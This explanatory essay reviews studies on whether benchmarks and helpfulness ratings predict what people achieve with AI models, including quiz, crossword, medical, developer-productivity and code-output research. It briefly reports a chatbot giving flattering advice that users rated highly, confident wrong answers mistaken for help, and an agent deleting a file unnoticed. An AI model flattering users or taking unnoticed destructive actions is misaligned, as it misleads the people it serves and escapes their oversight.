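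In one experiment, 342 crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, half of them with a model's help. In another, 350 people spent half an hour on a crossword with a model available in a chat window. Both groups then rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Quiz answers correct | Quiz helpfulness | Crossword letters correct | Crossword helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
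| GPT-3, large, tuned | 69% | 4.60 | 63% | 3.14 |
| GPT-3, small, tuned | 52% | 3.84 | 47% | 2.27 |
| GPT-3, large, untuned | 48% | 3.52 | 55% | 1.92 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 54% | 3.26 | 56% | 2.20 |

In the quiz, people using the tuned large model got 21 percentage points more answers right than people using the untuned one (margin of error about 7 points). They also needed fewer queries, 1.8 per question instead of 2.7. This is direct evidence that a tuned model can help people achieve more. Users also rated it the best of the four models, which matched their quiz results. However, instruction tuning can include imitating example answers as well as training on ratings, so this result doesn't show how much preference ratings contributed.

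Part of the tuned model's advantage was that it took less skill to use. Someone using the untuned model found that typing "cancer is caused by..." worked better than asking what causes cancer. An expert might have got more out of the untuned model than the crowd workers did, just as worked examples in the prompt restored some of GPT-3's lost benchmark scores. But a model that responds to an ordinary question is more useful to most people.

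Ratings predicted results less well in the crossword task. People again preferred the large tuned model, but it led to significantly more correct letters on only one of the five puzzles. On another, people with the tuned models did worse. The small tuned model was rated second for helpfulness but came last in accuracy. When someone asked it who had won the 2018 World Cup, it named the United States (France won). Lee and colleagues suggest that people mistook fluent, confident errors for help. The small model's accuracy wasn't significantly below that of the two untuned models, so it is safer to conclude only that its higher ratings didn't come with better results. In the experiments on flattering advice, people likewise gave higher ratings to the chatbot that left them less willing to repair a relationship.

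People usually did better with models that answered the quiz questions more accurately on their own, but there were exceptions. The small tuned model was the least accurate on nutrition by itself, yet people using it tied for the best results. On American foreign policy, untuned GPT-3 was the most accurate alone and Jumbo the least, but people did better with Jumbo than with GPT-3. Each subject had only six questions, so these reversals may not generalize.

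Different questions about preference can also favour different models. In a third experiment, 189 people chatted with the models about everyday social situations and marked individual replies. They judged the large tuned model more fluent, sensible and interesting than untuned GPT-3. But when they marked replies that put them off talking to the chatbot again, the two tied, with 91% of each model's replies unmarked. Untuned GPT-3 did better on one quality, how specific its replies were to what the person had just said.

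Lee and colleagues illustrate this by generating five replies to "I have a cat." The tuned model asked for the cat's name all five times. The untuned model asked what kind of cat it was and asked for more details, but it also replied "This sentence is false." They suspect that specific replies kept people interested. All four models scored between 87% and 91% on this question, so it did little to distinguish them. When people rated whether they would want to talk to the chatbot again, the tuned model scored slightly higher (4.09 out of 5, against 3.80), though the difference could be due to chance.

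Results can also depend on how researchers define effort. When people wrote metaphors with the models' help, they edited the tuned model's suggestions least, which suggests its text was closest to what they wanted. But they finished sooner and made fewer queries with untuned GPT-3.

### When the user has to supply the facts

On the foreign policy questions, both large versions of GPT-3 were more accurate alone than people were with their help. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues at Oxford found a much larger gap of more than 60 percentage points with newer models.

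In a typical medical benchmark, the model gets a full description of a case and has to give the diagnosis. A patient with a bad headache may not know that a stiff neck matters, and so may not mention it. Omissions like this contributed to the gap in the Oxford trial, and a model's score on complete cases is little evidence of how well it handles them.

The trial is strong evidence that benchmarks can greatly overstate how much a model will help, but weaker evidence that they rank models in the wrong order. A benchmark could overstate every model's usefulness by 60 points and still identify the best one. The models in this trial also averaged close to 100% when tested alone, which left little room for their scores to differ enough to rank them.

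Ratings might not have revealed the problem either. A patient who gets a clear answer based on incomplete symptoms has no correct diagnosis to compare it with, and the lay readers in Shekar and colleagues' experiment accepted most of the weak medical answers they saw. The trial didn't compare tuned models with untuned ones, so it can't show whether preference tuning helped or hurt.

Asking for missing information may be a skill that developers could train. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, one participant wanted the assistant to ask clarifying questions instead of making assumptions. A benchmark that requires an immediate answer gives no credit for such questions, and a rater who sees only the first reply may prefer a model that answers at once.

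Ratings predict results better when people can see whether the job is getting done, as in Gan and colleagues' audio study. People find it much harder to judge how long the job would have taken without AI.

### Feeling faster and being faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers' impressions with how long their work took. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their projects for an average of five years. These large open-source projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

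The developers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each job. When allowed AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models. Because they had defined the jobs in advance, AI couldn't make them look more productive by helping them write longer code or split one job into several.

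Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

Reiter cites the trial as proof that neither benchmarks nor people's impressions can replace a controlled study. He has a good case when it comes to measuring the size of a benefit, since leading models were already doing very well on coding benchmarks and the developers were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time. But the developers were comparing AI with no AI, whereas a preference rating compares one model with another. If people overestimate every model's help by about the same amount, their ratings can still put the models in the right order. The trial didn't test this, nor did it compare models with and without preference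 tuning.

The slowdown also may not apply to other programmers or later models. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects had high standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The margin of error ran from a 2% to a 39% slowdown. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence that five had contributed, but they couldn't completely rule out that the experiment's design had also played a part.

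METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers were using agents, which can carry out a whole job on their own. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the original developers' time by 18% and the new developers' time by 4%. Both margins of error include zero, but METR believes the true speedup is probably larger, because developers avoided the experiment when they expected AI to help most.

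Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some jobs because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others declined to take part at all, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, tried to adjust for the missing jobs and developers and estimated a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure.

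AI probably did speed up many of these developers by early 2026, and the 2025 slowdown is now mainly evidence of how badly people judge their own productivity. The developers also strongly prefer to work with AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People may sincerely prefer AI because it makes work more comfortable, even when a job takes just as long, so their preference doesn't show how much time it saves.

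METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand, but that the project didn't really need. Counting all the hours saved would overstate how useful the AI was.

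METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### More code but few more releases

Companies can also track how much work people produce with AI, without relying on anyone's impressions. Demirer, Musolff and Yang used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to study how much of the extra code became finished software. Their first results covered more than 100,000 developers, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*. With agents that write code alongside the developer, lines of code rose by 741% and proposed code changes by 65%, but software releases rose by only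 20%. These developers were writing about seven times as much code for each release as before.

Newer figures from MIT Sloan in September 2026 show coding activity up by as much as 180% and releases up by 30%, but downloads didn't rise to match. The researchers attribute this to human bottlenecks, since people still have to test, review and approve the code.

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found a similar pattern in work records from more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software firms, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). After firms adopted coding agents, they produced 30% more lines of code, but their rate of completing features showed no statistically significant change. The share of proposed changes that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing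 new code* reports that the average review time grew from about 7 days to 10.5.

Someone who watches an agent write a day's code in an hour will feel more productive, and measured by the amount of code written, they are. But part of the work falls to the colleague who reviews the code, and the first person's rating doesn't include that colleague's time. A benchmark can miss it too, because unit tests check whether code works, not how long a reviewer needs to understand it.

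Neither study assigned AI tools at random, so other changes at the same time may explain part of the results. Releases and features vary in size, and counting them misses any improvement in quality. Because the studies compare developers with and without AI tools, they can't show whether preference tuning contributed to the gains or to the extra reviewing.

### Judging finished work

Some newer evaluations, such as OpenAI's GDPval (2025), combine parts of both approaches. GDPval uses preference ratings, but the raters are experienced professionals judging work from their own occupation, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. They compare a model's version with a human professional's without knowing which is which. A nurse is much more likely than a member of the public to notice that a care plan leaves out a drug interaction.

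GDPval therefore addresses two common complaints, that benchmark tasks are unlike real work and that ordinary raters miss mistakes. But it evaluates only the finished document, so a win for the model is weak evidence of how much time it saves. A lawyer might need three hours to check a brief that the model wrote in three minutes. Each task also comes with written instructions, so GDPval can't measure what happens when someone forgets to mention an important fact, as the patients in the Oxford trial did.

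Arena's Agent Mode, which ranks agents from records of real sessions, is closer to how people use models. Users have to describe the job in their own words, and the record can show that an agent deleted a file without the user noticing. But a session can go smoothly and still produce a report that nobody needed. Arena would have to follow up with users after they had tried to use the work to find that out.

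A direct test of preference tuning would randomly assign people to use the untuned or tuned version of the same model, give them real tasks and measure what they achieved. Lee and colleagues' quiz comes closest, but it dates from 2022 and the tuning may have included more than preference ratings. The table compares the measures in these studies with what people achieved.

| Study | Measure | Outcome | Did the measure predict it? |
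|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues | Coding benchmark scores | Time per task | Partly: higher scores went with faster work, with shrinking gains |
| Mozannar and colleagues | Suggestions accepted | Time per task | Partly: GPT-3.5 came first on both, but the two CodeLlama models swapped places |
| Lee and colleagues, quiz | Model's accuracy alone | Users' correct answers | Usually, with exceptions in two subjects |
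| Lee and colleagues, quiz | Helpfulness ratings | Users' correct answers | Yes for the best model, but not for the order of the rest |
| Lee and colleagues, crosswords | Helpfulness ratings | Correct letters | Yes for the best model overall, but the second-highest rated came last |
| Bean and colleagues | Models' accuracy alone | Conditions that users named | No: 94.9% alone, under 34.5% with users |
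| Gan and colleagues | Benchmark scores | Steps completed | Moderately: correlation of about 0.50 across seven models |
| Gan and colleagues | User satisfaction | Steps completed | Well: correlation of 0.87 across seven models |
| Becker and colleagues | Developers' estimates of time saved | Measured time | No: they felt 20% faster and were 19% slower |
| Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Amount of code written | Software releases | Only loosely: code rose far more than releases |
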